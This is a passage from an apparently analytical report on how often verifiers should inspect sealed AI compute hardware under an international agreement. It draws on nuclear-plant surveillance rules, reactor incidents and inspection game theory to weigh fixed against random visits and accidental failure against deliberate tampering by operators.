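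The encryption keys are then another physical target. Confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data encrypted during use, can also prove which software is running. But current versions usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a document from a workshop hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. The document therefore calls for enclosures that can prevent such attacks, or at least detect and record them. To protect weights, the enclosure has to erase the keys when it detects tampering, or an alarm has to bring guards in time.

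Inspections are still necessary because these protections can fail or someone can disable them. Inspectors can test whether the alarm works, whether the bandwidth limit is still in place, and whether the key-erasing circuit has power. The interval between tests determines how long the weights might go unprotected.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Proposals for AI agreements often cite the IAEA as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's system a "vital role model", pointing to its combination of inspections, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and accounting. The paper's examples of success are the exposure of Iran's undeclared facilities and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. These cases support using several independent methods, but they provide little evidence about whether inspectors should check a declared site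 every month or every three months.

The IAEA's calculation starts from a significant quantity, and AI has no agreed equivalent. The nuclear figures depend on the physics of the materials, and both they and the conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries. The amount of computing that makes a model dangerous depends on the training data, the methods and the intended use. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they think agreements may later have to cover other uses of computing, such as further training of an existing model.

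An operator that already has a capable model could give it a forbidden ability very quickly. If the further training took 10^23 operations, an illustrative figure, the example site could finish in about seven hours. A trained model leaves much less work to do than raw data, much as plutonium metal has a far shorter conversion time than spent fuel. An agreement might therefore need separate deadlines for sites that hold strong models and sites that do not.

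Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, reduces the computing needed for a given capability, so the same sealed chips can produce it sooner. The nuclear schedule does not have this problem, which Scher and Thiergart count among the core difficulties of verification.

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 operations when an agreement takes effect, so the example site could produce it in 290 days. Subtracting the assumed 14 days for inspection, analysis and response leaves a longest permissible interval of about 275 days. The table shows how that interval shrinks if the computing needed halves each year or falls to a third each year. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, since no agreed rate exists for a treaty to use.

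| Years after the agreement | Longest T if the need halves each year | Longest T if the need falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 days | 275 days |
| 1 | 131 days | 82 days |
| 2 | 58 days | 18 days |
| 3 | 22 days | None |

Visiting at a fixed interval of 90 days would seem cautious at first, but the interval would become too long after about 18 months at the slower rate and after 11 months at the faster one. In the third year at the faster rate, the tamperer would need less time than the 14 days the verifier needs after arriving, so visits alone could no longer meet the deadline.

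These numbers may overstate the danger, because an agreement that restricted research as well as computing could slow algorithmic progress, and a secret project might not have the best methods. But a state could also develop better methods in secret, and the verifier would then be using an outdated rate. Setting T below the calculated limit would be safer, though choosing how far below requires an estimate of what the other side might be hiding.

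A legal threshold also needs updating, because the models that an operator can train below it will become more capable. With the same chips and utilisation, the example site will always need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so an inspector who watches only for that total will see no reason to visit more often. To keep the same protection, the parties would have to lower the threshold and shorten T together.

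The state-level approach suggests how to manage this. The IAEA writes an implementation plan for each state every year, can change it during the year, and reassesses states' technical capabilities at set intervals. An AI agreement could also require regular recalculation. Instead of setting a permanent number of days, it could specify the formula, who supplies the estimate of algorithmic progress, and how often the parties must update T. At the faster rate in the table, even an annual update would have to allow for a threefold change before the next one. The IAEA's time categories are too coarse to copy, since even the shortest covers routes that take up to two years, during which the same rate would cut the computing needed to a ninth.

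## How nuclear plants set intervals and check sealed equipment less often

US nuclear power plants have written intervals, in days or months, for checking their safety equipment, while the AI proposals have no such intervals. The intervals are meant for accidental failures, such as a valve left in the wrong position or a sensor that has stopped working, and plants guard against sabotage separately. The plants also have a rule that lets staff check locked or sealed equipment less often, and an operator of sealed AI hardware would want a similar allowance from a verifier.

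### The exception for locked and sealed valves

Each plant's licence contains technical specifications, which state the conditions the plant must maintain, the checks staff must carry out, and what they must do when a condition is not met. One check covers the pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor, because a single closed valve could block the water even if every pump worked. Staff confirm at a set interval, commonly 31 days, that each valve in these pipes is in its correct position, but they can skip any valve that is "locked, sealed, or otherwise secured in position".

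A regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, asked what counts as a locked valve. The NRC answered in *Standard Technical Specifications Surveillance Sections* (1977), a guidance note for inspectors that starts from the dictionary definition of a lock. Something must physically stop a hand-operated valve from moving, and the plant must control how staff remove the restraint. The NRC prefers a key or combination lock but also accepts a seal that shows unauthorised manipulation, such as a cable secured with a lead seal. A tag on the handwheel is not enough, and neither is removing the handwheel while leaving the valve stem free to move.

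Staff must cut power to a valve's electric motor by a positive action, such as pulling the fuses, and must have specific instructions for restoring power.

A lead seal can stop a worker from turning the wrong valve by mistake, because having to cut the seal will probably make them wonder whether they have permission. It would hardly stop a saboteur, since it is easy to cut. If the handwheel only had a tag, a worker could turn it without noticing the tag, and nothing would show afterwards that the valve had moved. By the same standard, a spare network port in an AI enclosure would count as secured if a sealed plug blocked it, but not if it only had a "do not use" label.

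Staff sometimes have to check a locked valve anyway. The containment, the building that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, has valves that close off the pipes through its walls. If one of these valves fails, staff must block the pipe another way, for example with a closed manual valve. They must then check regularly that the pipe is still blocked, every 31 days if the device blocking it is outside the containment.

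The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group, proposed letting staff verify a locked or sealed device "by administrative means", such as checking key-control records, without going to the valve. The proposal, *Allow administrative means of position verification for locked or sealed valves* (1999), is usually called TSTF-269. TSTF's proposals are known as travelers, and the NRC adds the ones it approves to later editions of its standard specifications, according to the NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-600*.

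The first premise of the argument for TSTF-269 is that staff put the device in the right position. Later checks are needed only to make sure that nobody has moved it by accident. A lock or seal has the same purpose, so staff need only confirm that the controls on the lock are still in force. TSTF adds that staff should not remove a lock or seal just to check the device's position.

The standard specifications already allowed administrative checks in high-radiation areas. Few people can enter these areas, so a device is unlikely to be in the wrong position once staff have verified it. Administrative checks also reduce the radiation staff receive. For devices inside the containment, staff can wait to do the check until the plant is about to leave cold shutdown, and can skip it then if they have done it within the past 92 days. Controlled entry to an AI server room could likewise justify fewer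 seal checks if the verifier can trust the entry records.

The NRC approved an early version of TSTF-269 in July 1998 and asked for changes to a later version in May 1999. One change was to exempt locked valves in the secondary containment from the routine check, as an earlier traveler had done for the primary containment. The NRC staff preferred this to the draft's requirement of an administrative check every 31 days. The task force's June 1999 record lists the revised version as active, without a final NRC decision.

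Plants still check some sealed equipment often. In some containments, staff must verify every 31 days that the purge valves, which are ventilation valves about 48 inches across, are sealed closed. Engineers had been unable to show conclusively that these valves would shut in time during a major loss of coolant, and an open one would leave a large breach in the containment. The interval is also shorter when a plant depends on a single barrier. Purge valves with flexible seals normally need a leak test every 184 days, but one version of the specifications suggests 92 days when the plant relies on one closed valve to block the pipe. For an AI site, this would mean checking the seal on the only door of a weight store more often than the seals on servers inside a guarded room.

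A later traveler, TSTF-541, covers valves and ventilation dampers that move automatically in an accident. Staff normally test whether they move when signaled. A valve already locked in its accident position cannot pass this test, so the rules would treat the system as failed even though it would still work. Staff could then have to take unnecessary action that disturbs the plant. TSTF-541 exempts valves and dampers secured in their accident position from the test.

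The NRC and the task force had been discussing the problem since 2008, and the NRC rejected an earlier solution in 2009. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* of the August 2019 revision calls the attempt to clarify the rules worthwhile.

### Deriving an interval for accidental failure

Some of these intervals came from experience and judgement. TSTF's text gives that basis for the 92-day limit inside the containment. If the operator knows roughly how often the equipment fails, a simple calculation can help set an interval.

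Suppose an item fails at random r times a year on average, and staff can discover a failure only at the next check. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so on average it happens halfway through and stays undiscovered for half an interval, T/2. Multiplying the number of failures a year by this delay in years gives the fraction of time for which the item is failed and nobody knows:

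unnoticed fraction ≈ r × T/2.

The formula assumes that r is constant, every check finds the fault, and repair is quick. It also requires rT to be small, because an item that has already failed cannot fail again before the next check.

The table uses a failure rate of 0.01 a year, or one failure per item per century. The last column applies this rate to the hypothetical 7,200-accelerator site described earlier, which has 900 sealed servers with one tamper sensor each.

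| Interval between checks | Average delay before discovery | Fraction of time failed and unnoticed | Dead sensors among 900 at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 15.5 days | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.125% | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| 3.5 years | 21 months | 1.75% | 16 |

A verifier can also choose the fraction of time, u, that a sensor may be dead and unnoticed, and calculate the interval between checks as T = 2u/r, where r is the sensor's failure rate. If u is 0.1%, T is 73 days at a failure rate of 0.01 a year and about 15 days at 0.05 a year.

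The formula on its own always favours more frequent checks. Checking has costs, though, and some of them reduce safety. If a check takes the item out of service for a time τ, the item is unavailable for a fraction τ/T because of checking. Adding this to rT/2 gives a total that is smallest when

T = √(2τ/r).

If the fault rate r is 0.01 a year and each check takes four hours, the best interval is about 110 days, which leaves the item unavailable about 0.3% of the time. Monthly checks would nearly double this to 0.58%, because the extra time spent checking would exceed the downtime saved by finding faults sooner. For a sealed server, downtime during a check may matter less if an inspector stands beside it while the sensor is off.

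A technician can also leave an item faulty after checking it, for instance by forgetting to reconnect a sensor. If this happens in one check out of 500, and only the next check would reveal it, the item is out of action for an extra 0.2% of the time on average. That is more than the 0.125% from random failures under quarterly checks. Lengthening the interval does not reduce this percentage, because there are fewer errors but each lasts longer. Having a second person look at the item before leaving would help more.

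Testing and inspection also cause wear. Each test of an emergency pump puts some strain on it, and each opening of an AI enclosure wears its connectors and hinges and interrupts the record of what is inside. Part of the chance of failure therefore depends on the number of tests, and only the rest grows with the time since the last test. Staff who assume that all of it grows with time will overestimate the harm of a longer interval.

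### The approved method for changing an interval

*Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), combines such calculations with rules for making the decision. The NRC approved the method, usually called NEI 04-10, in September 2007. Under the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009), a plant can apply to move most of its intervals out of the licence and into a list it controls. The licence still specifies what staff must check, and the plant must use NEI 04-10 to change how often.

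The plant cannot set every interval itself. The NRC excluded checks that follow an event, checks that another programme already schedules, and checks whose interval depends on the condition of the equipment. For example, a healthy backup battery might need a capacity test every 60 months, but the interval drops to 12 or 24 months if the battery has degraded or passed 85% of its expected life. The plant may not relax the conditions that trigger the shorter intervals. An AI agreement could have a similar rule for the batteries that power tamper sensors.

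A plant using NEI 04-10 first chooses an interval to change and gives a reason, such as cost, wear, errors caused by the test, radiation dose to staff, or the risk of interrupting production. Repeated failures can be a reason to shorten an interval. The plant also checks whether it has promised the NRC to keep the existing interval.

Staff normally move to the next usual interval, for example from one month to three and then to six. A bigger jump would probably need to happen in phases. After lengthening an interval under the programme, the plant needs three satisfactory checks in a row before it can do so again, or two if the new interval is longer than six months. A plant that has just moved to quarterly checks would therefore need nine months of good results before moving to six-monthly checks, and another 18 months before moving to yearly ones.

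These runs are weak evidence that a single item is reliable. An item that fails once every two years on average would still have a 69% chance of passing three quarterly checks in a row. An AI site with 900 identical sensors would provide much better evidence, because it would accumulate 675 sensor-years in nine months. If no sensor failed in that time, the verifier could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.5% a year, assuming the sensors fail independently.

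The plant then uses a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how much the longer interval would add to the risk of an accident. This model combines the chances of equipment failures, human errors and events such as fires to calculate the yearly chances of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radioactive material. NEI sets limits on both.

| What the limit covers | Yearly chance of core damage | Yearly chance of a large early release |
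|---|---|---|
| Increase from changing one interval | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Increase from all interval changes together | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Plant's total risk, when using the limit for all changes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

As a simplified example, suppose an emergency happens once in 10,000 years on average and damages the core if one particular valve has failed. The valve's failure rate is 0.01 a year. Moving from quarterly to six-monthly checks raises the fraction of time the valve has an undetected failure from 0.125% to 0.25%. The yearly chance of core damage rises by 0.00125 × 1/10,000, or about 1 in 8 million, which is within the limit for one change. If the emergency happened once in 1,000 years, the increase would be about 1 in 800,000, too large for the plant to make the change without a backup for the valve.

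Because failure rates are uncertain, the plant repeats the calculation with the rate tripled. In the example, the increase would become about 1 in 2.7 million, still within the limit. If the increase exceeds the limit only when the rate is tripled, the plant may continue but must justify doing so. If staff cannot tell which failures build up with time and which are caused by use, they must assume that all of them build up with time.

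The method also covers the spacing of checks on backup equipment. Suppose two cameras cover the same door, so the verifier loses sight of it only if both fail. If an inspector tests both cameras on the same day, the average chance that both have failed unnoticed is r²T²/3. Testing one camera halfway between tests of the other reduces this to 5r²T²/24, or 37.5% less, because the cameras are never both at the end of a long period without a test. With a failure rate r of 0.1 a year and a test interval T of one year, the chance falls from 0.33% to 0.21%.

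NEI points out that these independent failures usually matter less than common-cause failures, in which one problem, such as a faulty batch of cameras, disables both items. Staggering helps here too, because an inspector who finds one camera dead can check the other immediately. Under the formulas NEI quotes for a pair, staggering the tests roughly halves the common-cause risk, as long as common-cause failures are a small share of the total.

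An expert panel makes the final decision. It includes a risk analyst, a specialist in the equipment, the coordinator of the plant's checks, and managers from engineering, operations and maintenance. They consider factors the risk model may not include, such as the manufacturer's recommendations, a harsh environment, and whether the test helps keep the equipment working by spreading lubricant or cleaning electrical contacts.

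After changing an inspection interval, the plant has to monitor the equipment. If a check fails, staff assess whether the longer interval contributed to the failure. If it did, the panel must restore the previous interval.

An AI agreement could adopt much of this procedure without the risk model. No accepted model connects a dead tamper sensor to the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, so the parties would have no risk estimate to compare with NEI's limits. But they could start with a short interval, lengthen it one step at a time after enough satisfactory checks, and return to the shorter interval if a failure had lasted longer because of the change. They would need to agree in advance who sits on the panel. At a nuclear plant, everyone on it works for the operator, which a rival state would find hard to accept.

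### How much plants have used the method

The NRC approved a programme of this kind for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania in 2006. Many other plants followed, according to *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights* (Li and Billings, 2018). The Callaway plant in Missouri got its approval in July 2011 but had lengthened only two intervals by December 2017, one for a weekly inspection of large batteries and the other for a test of devices that help shut down the reactor.

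Callaway may not be typical. Li and Billings mention one consultant who had worked on about 100 such evaluations at various plants. They give no industry total, but the difficulties they describe seem to have been common. Several departments had to cooperate to gather the data, and many plants lacked the staff to prepare and review the evaluations. Staff at some sites did not understand the procedure or had not settled who was responsible for it. Callaway's risk analysts originally ran the whole programme, and progress became easier when other staff took over the administration.

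Some tests also satisfied several requirements, and some requirements needed several tests. Callaway's third evaluation, of the system that starts emergency equipment, covered so many components that the analysts struggled to identify everything a longer interval would affect. An equipment specialist split the test into smaller ones so that some functions could keep their old interval. This cut the estimated increase in core-damage risk by 45% and the estimated increase in the risk of a large early release by 96%. A verifier could split the checks on an AI enclosure in the same way, for example keeping a short interval for the key-erasing circuit while lengthening the one for the door hinges.

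Equipment may also fail at a different rate when staff check it less often. Cofre-Martel, Rochon and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Bayesian Method for Estimating Potential Impact of Increase in STI*, using records of emergency pumps at three plants. Each pump had failed only one inspection in more than 20 years, so the records could not directly show whether the rate would change. The researchers also considered three inspections that had found problems short of failure, and assigned each problem a 50% to 70% chance of becoming a failure under a longer interval. This raised the expected number of failures from 3 to 4.7.

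In their model, the failure rate increased almost linearly with the interval, mostly because fewer inspections meant fewer opportunities to repair the pump before it failed. The result is tentative because the researchers assumed some of the degradation for illustration and chose the probabilities by judgement. If it is right, the formula rT/2 understates how much longer intervals increase the unnoticed fraction, because r rises along with T. In the extreme case where r is proportional to T, moving from quarterly to yearly checks would raise the unnoticed fraction from 0.125% to 2%, rather than to the 0.5% expected if r were constant. Equipment that ages, such as a battery in a tamper sensor, is more likely to behave like this than a simple wire seal.

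Digital equipment that tests itself could allow longer intervals. *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023) proposes three ways to use the self-tests within NEI 04-10. The most cautious leaves them out of the risk calculation and uses them only to monitor the equipment after the plant has lengthened the interval. A less cautious approach includes in the calculation the benefit of detecting failures early enough for staff to repair them. If neither works, the plant can split a large test and lengthen the interval only for the functions of most interest.

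The possible gain depends on how many faults the self-test can find. If it finds 90% of them immediately and repairs are quick, only a tenth of failures wait for the next inspection. At a failure rate of 0.01 a year, an item inspected yearly would then have an unnoticed failure 0.05% of the time, less than with quarterly inspections and no self-test. Muhlheim and colleagues say that current practice is to double an interval at most, and they are investigating whether plants could extend intervals much more.

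Their evidence is still limited. Slow access to proprietary data, and then the pandemic, delayed their pilot study, although a power company later supplied failure records and its own evaluations. They also accept that self-tests cannot replace all inspections. In an AI enclosure, a self-test could find a failed sensor within minutes, but the verifier would need to know that a healthy signal came from the sensor itself.

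### Failures that locks and checks did not reveal

On 26 December 1985, the Rancho Seco plant in California lost power to its main control system. Valves moved to half open, as designed, and too much water flowed into a steam generator. An operator could not close the valve that controlled the flow, and then tried a manual valve on the same line, but it was stuck open and would not move even with a wrench. The excess water cooled the reactor system too far.

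The manual valve was locked open, its normal position. According to the NRC's *Issue 127*, the plant had not lubricated or otherwise maintained it during its 10 to 12 years of operation. The engineering code required no regular test of valves like this, only a record that each was locked or sealed in its correct position. The valve would have passed every such check, even though nobody had confirmed that it could still move.

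About 100 similar valves at the plant had also gone without regular maintenance. The NRC estimated that maintaining such valves would cost about $15,000 a year per reactor, and that avoiding one day's shutdown would pay for the work over a plant's whole life. It still gave the issue a low priority in 1987 because it judged that the issue added very little to the risk of core damage. It dropped the issue after a review in 2010, concluding that later maintenance rules covered the problem.

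The risk study that the NRC consulted for its estimate did not include the failure of a manual valve to close. Operators do not normally use these valves to control flow, and the study gave no credit for improvised recoveries like the one attempted at Rancho Seco. A risk model cannot show the value of a check if it omits the failure that the check would find. NEI 04-10 has the same weakness. It partly compensates by having experts consider whether a test keeps equipment in working order, but this helps only if they think of the failure.

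A key-erasing circuit in a sealed AI enclosure could fail in the same way if its battery ran down behind an intact seal. Inspectors who check only the seal would not discover the failure until an intruder opened the enclosure and the keys survived. They therefore need to test the circuit's power at its own interval, preferably without opening the enclosure.

The Palisades plant in Michigan ran its reactor for about a year and a half with valves in a ventilation line locked open when they should have been closed, leaving a path through the containment. TSTF-269's reasoning depends on staff having set the valve correctly before locking it. If they did not, later checks of the key records will not reveal the error. Having a second person independently verify the position before the valve is locked could prevent this, and the same precaution would suit the first sealing of an AI enclosure.

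The NRC's *Task II.E.4* estimated about 1.1 containment breaches per 100 reactors per year, based on Palisades and three cases of holes in containment liners, all within five years. It assumed that two of the four breaches had lasted about a year and a half and one had lasted a year, while staff had found the other immediately. On these figures, a containment had an undetected breach about 1% of the time. Full leak tests, which found almost all breaches, took place only about every three and a half years. With a breach rate r of 0.011 a year and a test interval T of 3.5 years, the formula rT/2 gives 1.9%, which is reasonably close for an estimate based on four cases.

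The NRC considered two remedies. Plants whose containments normally run at a controlled pressure could monitor them continuously and find a breach in about three days. The others could do a pressure test every quarter, so a breach would go undetected for a month and a half on average. Continuous monitoring would also cost less, at about $80,000 to install and $20,000 a year to run, compared with about $250,000 to set up the quarterly test and $40,000 a year to run it. Together, the remedies would have reduced the share of time with an undetected breach to about 0.16%, at a total cost of $160 million for 143 reactors.

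The issue deserved medium priority on cost and benefit alone, but the NRC gave it high priority because the estimated frequency exceeded its goal for the loss of a whole layer of protection. Its staff then reviewed the relevant incident reports from 1965 to 1983. Fewer than 5% involved large leaks with a direct path to the outside air, and only a few breaches had gone undetected for long.

The review put the probability of an undetected large opening in the containment at about 7% for pressurised-water reactors, the most common reactor type. But it found that even a tenfold increase in leakage would add little to the overall risk from the accidents it considered, so the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. It left more severe accidents, in which the containment matters most, to other programmes.

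An open containment valve does harm only if a reactor accident happens while it is open, and the chance of an accident is mostly independent of whether the valve is open. The NRC could therefore multiply two small probabilities and accept a breach that lasted for months. A verifier could reason the same way about a tamper sensor that fails by chance, but only if a potential intruder does not know it has failed.

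## How deliberate tampering changes the calculation

At the example site, with 900 sealed servers and quarterly checks, about one tamper sensor is dead and unnoticed at any moment. About one in 800 random accidents would affect that sensor's server. But an insider who knew which sensor had failed would target that server, and an insider who could disable a sensor would not need to wait for a failure.

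When the same person causes a fault and exploits it, the two events are no longer independent. Multiplying their probabilities, as the NRC did for open containment valves, would then greatly understate the risk.

### The assumptions behind longer intervals

The argument for checking equipment less often depends on six assumptions. They are reasonable for a valve that somebody might leave in the wrong position by mistake, but someone tampering deliberately can make all six false.

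If inspections are T days apart, an accidental failure happens on average T/2 days before the next one, but a tamperer can act just after an inspection and have the full T days before the next. If each inspection independently finds the problem with probability d, the average time to detection is T/d − T/2 for an accident and T/d for tampering timed this way. With T at 30 days and d at 0.8, an accident goes undetected for 22.5 days on average and tampering for 37.5.

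Calculations for backup equipment assume that most units fail separately. In the earlier example of two cameras tested yearly, both had failed unnoticed only 0.33% of the time. But a tamperer who wants to use the door will disable both on the same evening. A tamperer who knows where inspectors look can also make changes elsewhere, and the second inspection will then miss them for the same reason as the first.

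Plants also lengthen the interval between checks after a run of satisfactory results. Under NEI's rule, an AI operator that behaved well for 27 months could move from quarterly to yearly checks, giving it a year to cheat instead of three months. Successful tampering also produces a clean record. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting ongoing tampering, three checks in a row would all miss it less than 1% of the time. If the tamperer uses a method that each check detects only 20% of the time, all three would miss it 51% of the time. The record still helps predict how often sensors fail by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence of what the operator will do next year.

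The fourth assumption, which TSTF-269 also makes, is that the first verification was sound. If an operator altered a server before the verifier sealed it, a shorter T does not help. TSTF's objection to removing a seal just to check what it secures is also weaker here, because a verifier who suspects tampering has a reason to occasionally unseal and check a few randomly chosen units.

A stuck valve normally stays stuck until the inspector arrives, so a check that looks in the right place will find it. Someone who installs a bypass cable may remove it before the inspection, and the same kind of check could then miss the tampering.

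Checks of records assume that whoever keeps the records is honest. A nuclear operator can make mistakes in its key log, but it rarely has a motive to invent entries, since an accident would damage its own plant. At an AI site, the operator that keeps the log may also have opened the enclosure. The verifier would need its own copy of the log, made at the time, or a record that neither side could change alone.

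### Fixed visits and random visits

If the verifier visits on known dates and checks only the current state of the equipment, an operator who removes a bypass cable before each visit will never fail a check, even if d is 1 and the visits are weekly.

Random visits remove this certainty. The verifier could draw a number every morning and visit if it falls in the lowest thirtieth of the range, so that visits average one every 30 days but each day is as likely as any other. If tampering lasts for L days and the visits average one every T days, the chance of finding it before it ends is

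1 − exp(−d × L/T).

For tampering that lasts 10 days, with d at 0.8, this is 1 − exp(−0.8 × 10/30), or about 23%. The table gives the chance for other durations, assuming the operator has no warning and leaves no trace.

| Duration of the tampering | Visits averaging one in 30 days | Visits averaging one in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 11% |
| 10 days | 23% | 68% |
| 30 days | 55% | 97% |
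| 100 days | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Splitting the tampering into short episodes does not help the operator, because ten 10-day episodes carry the same total risk of detection as one 100-day episode. But a single short episode is hard to detect through visits. To have a 90% chance of detecting one that lasts 10 days, the verifier would have to visit about every three and a half days.

If nobody can repair or replace the seal, the operator can no longer avoid detection by restoring the cable, so the inspection interval determines how late inspectors discover the tampering.

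Random timing matters less when tampering leaves lasting evidence. An operator who tampers just after a visit has an average of 37.5 days before discovery, whether visits occur every 30 days or randomly at the same average rate. About one in twenty gaps between random visits would exceed 90 days, so a verifier who relies on random visits also needs an upper limit on the time between them.

If the harm becomes irreversible at a particular moment, it matters whether the response comes before then, as well as how long the average delay is. In the earlier example, a hidden training run needs 29 days, and inspection, analysis and response take 14, so an inspector has to arrive within 15 days of the start. The table assumes that evidence lasts, that d is 0.8, and that the operator starts just after a visit.

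| Schedule | Chance of finding the tampering in time |
|---|---|
| Every 14 days, on known dates | 80% |
| At random, averaging one in 14 days | 58% |
| At random, averaging one in 30 days | 33% |
| Every 30 days, on known dates | 0% |

Fixed visits are therefore better when the verifier can visit often enough to meet the deadline. If it cannot, random visits at least make an operator who tampers risk being caught.

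### The best time for a single visit

Operators and inspectors must each guess what the other will do, so choosing inspection dates is a problem in game theory. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to 1960s analyses of arms control and surveys its later use in auditing and environmental control. Inspection games model a violation as someone's choice, unlike statistical fault testing, which treats the causes of faults as part of nature.

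Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, considered a simple version of the timing problem, in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits in a limited period and wants to find a violation as soon as possible. The inspector chooses the policy that minimizes the worst-case expected loss. The loss can be any continuous, increasing function of the delay in detection, and Diamond gives an explicit solution for a loss proportional to that delay.

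Suppose the period has length 1, which could stand for a year. The verifier makes one interim visit, at time t, and a guaranteed final inspection at the end. Each detects any violation that has already started, and a violation continues until it is detected. The violator fixes the starting time, s, in advance. The violation lasts t − s if the visit comes after it starts, and 1 − s if the visit comes before, because it then continues until the final inspection.

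If the verifier announces that its one inspection in a period of length 1 will be at time t, a violator can start at the beginning and go undetected for t, or start just after the inspection and go undetected for 1 − t. The verifier minimizes the longer of these times by inspecting at the midpoint, where both are 1/2.

Now suppose the verifier draws the date at random and keeps it secret. Let h(s) be the probability density of the visit at time s, so the chance that the visit falls in a short time Δ after s is about h(s)Δ. A violator who could start at s but waits for Δ gives up Δ of violation time. In return, the visit may fall during the wait, and the violator then has the rest of the period, about 1 − s, free of visits. The gain and the loss from waiting balance if

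h(s) × (1 − s) × Δ = Δ, so h(s) = 1/(1 − s).

The probabilities in this density must add up to 1. Between 0 and the latest visit date b, they add up to −ln(1 − b), which equals 1 when b = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The verifier therefore never visits in the last 37% of the period. A violator who starts at b knows that the visit is over and has 1 − b = 1/e of the period left before the final inspection. Starting earlier gives the same expected delay, and starting later gives less.

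By randomising, the verifier cuts the guaranteed expected delay from 1/2 to 1/e (about 0.37) of the period, or from six months to 4.4 if the period is a year. The verifier cannot do better, because the violator can also randomise, starting at once with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time before b. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) derives both strategies as a special case of a more general game.

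To use the result, the verifier draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and visits at time 1 − e^(−U). Over a one-year period, a draw of 0.1 means a visit on about day 35, 0.5 means day 144, and 0.9 means day 217. Choosing the day uniformly at random from the whole year would work less well, because a violator who started on the first day would have six months on average before the visit, the same as with an announced mid-year visit.

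Real inspections can miss violations. If the interim visit finds a violation with probability d, the guaranteed delay rises from e^(−1) to e^(−d), which is 0.449 when d is 0.8. Rothenstein and Zamir also allow for false alarms. After a false alarm, the violator knows that the only visit is over and can safely start immediately. This has little effect on the delay: for the same d, a 10% chance of a false alarm raises it only to 0.456. But their model assumes that both sides can tell a false alarm from a real one afterwards, which rival states may be unable to do.

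### What changes if the violator can see the visits

The 1/e result depends on what Rothenstein and Zamir call a silent inspection, which the operator does not notice unless it raises an alarm. A remote sensor reading could be silent, but the operator will notice a team of inspectors at the gate and, once they have left, will know how many visits remain.

A violator who can react has two sensible plans: start at once, or wait for the visit and start just after it. If the visit comes, on average, a fraction t of the way through the period, the expected delay before detection is t under the first plan and 1 − t under the second. One of these is at least 1/2, however the verifier randomises. The schedule that was best against a violator with a fixed plan does worse here than an announced visit in the middle of the year. Its average visit comes at 0.37 of the period, so a violator who waits for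 it has an expected delay of 0.63, or 7.6 months in a year, compared with six months for the announced visit.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, analysed both cases for the European Commission's research centre. One example is a spent nuclear fuel store at Lingen, Germany, where inspectors check seals on the casks. For a violator who reacts, they find that up to three interim visits hold the expected delay to 1/(1 + kd) of the period, where k is the number of visits. The table applies their formulas to a period of 12 months.

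| Interim visits | Chance that each finds the violation | Expected delay if the start is fixed in advance | Expected delay if the violator reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.4 months | 6.0 months |
| 1 | 80% | 5.4 months | 6.7 months |
| 2 | 100% | 2.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 2 | 80% | 3.4 months | 4.6 months |

Against a violator who reacts, only the product kd matters, where k is the number of visits and d is the chance that each visit detects a violation. One visit with a 78% chance of detection is as good as two with 39% each, so the cheaper arrangement is better. The best dates also depend on d. A single visit should take place in the middle of the year if detection is certain, but after about 5.3 months if d is 0.8, because a missed violation will continue until the end of the year.

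Practical restrictions also reduce the benefit of surprise. At the fuel store, the IAEA might have to join the quarterly visits of Euratom, the European inspectorate, which leaves only three possible dates. Against a violator with a fixed plan, the expected delay then rises from 4.4 months to 5.5, which is not much better than with an announced visit.

Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that inspectors who cannot agree on a model should prepare for a violator who reacts to inspections. The inspectors could then announce their dates without losing anything, which Avenhaus and Krieger admit is a surprising conclusion for a study of unannounced inspections. The model assumes that a violation stays visible until an inspection finds it, so the advice suits a broken seal on a fuel cask but not a cable that the operator can unplug before an announced visit.

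The advice also assumes that harm grows steadily with time. Suppose instead that a violation takes slightly more than three months and does all its damage on completion. If the verifier announces a single visit in the middle of the year, the violator can finish before it. But if the verifier secretly chooses the end of the third, sixth or ninth month, each with equal probability, any violation must span one of those dates or the final inspection. A visit that always detects a violation in progress then has at least a one-in-three chance of interrupting it, even if the violator watches for the visit before starting. For a hidden training run, the chance of interrupting it before completion is closer to the real problem than the average delay.

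A verifier can publish its procedure for choosing inspection dates at random without publishing the dates. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who commits to a randomised schedule in this way. In that model, the operator acts legally as long as inspections remain. If an agreement gives the verifier a yearly quota of visits, and the operator can count them, the risk of tampering is highest after the last visit. The verifier could keep one visit in reserve until late in the year, or the agreement could leave the number of visits unspecified.

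### When the risk of discovery is enough to deter

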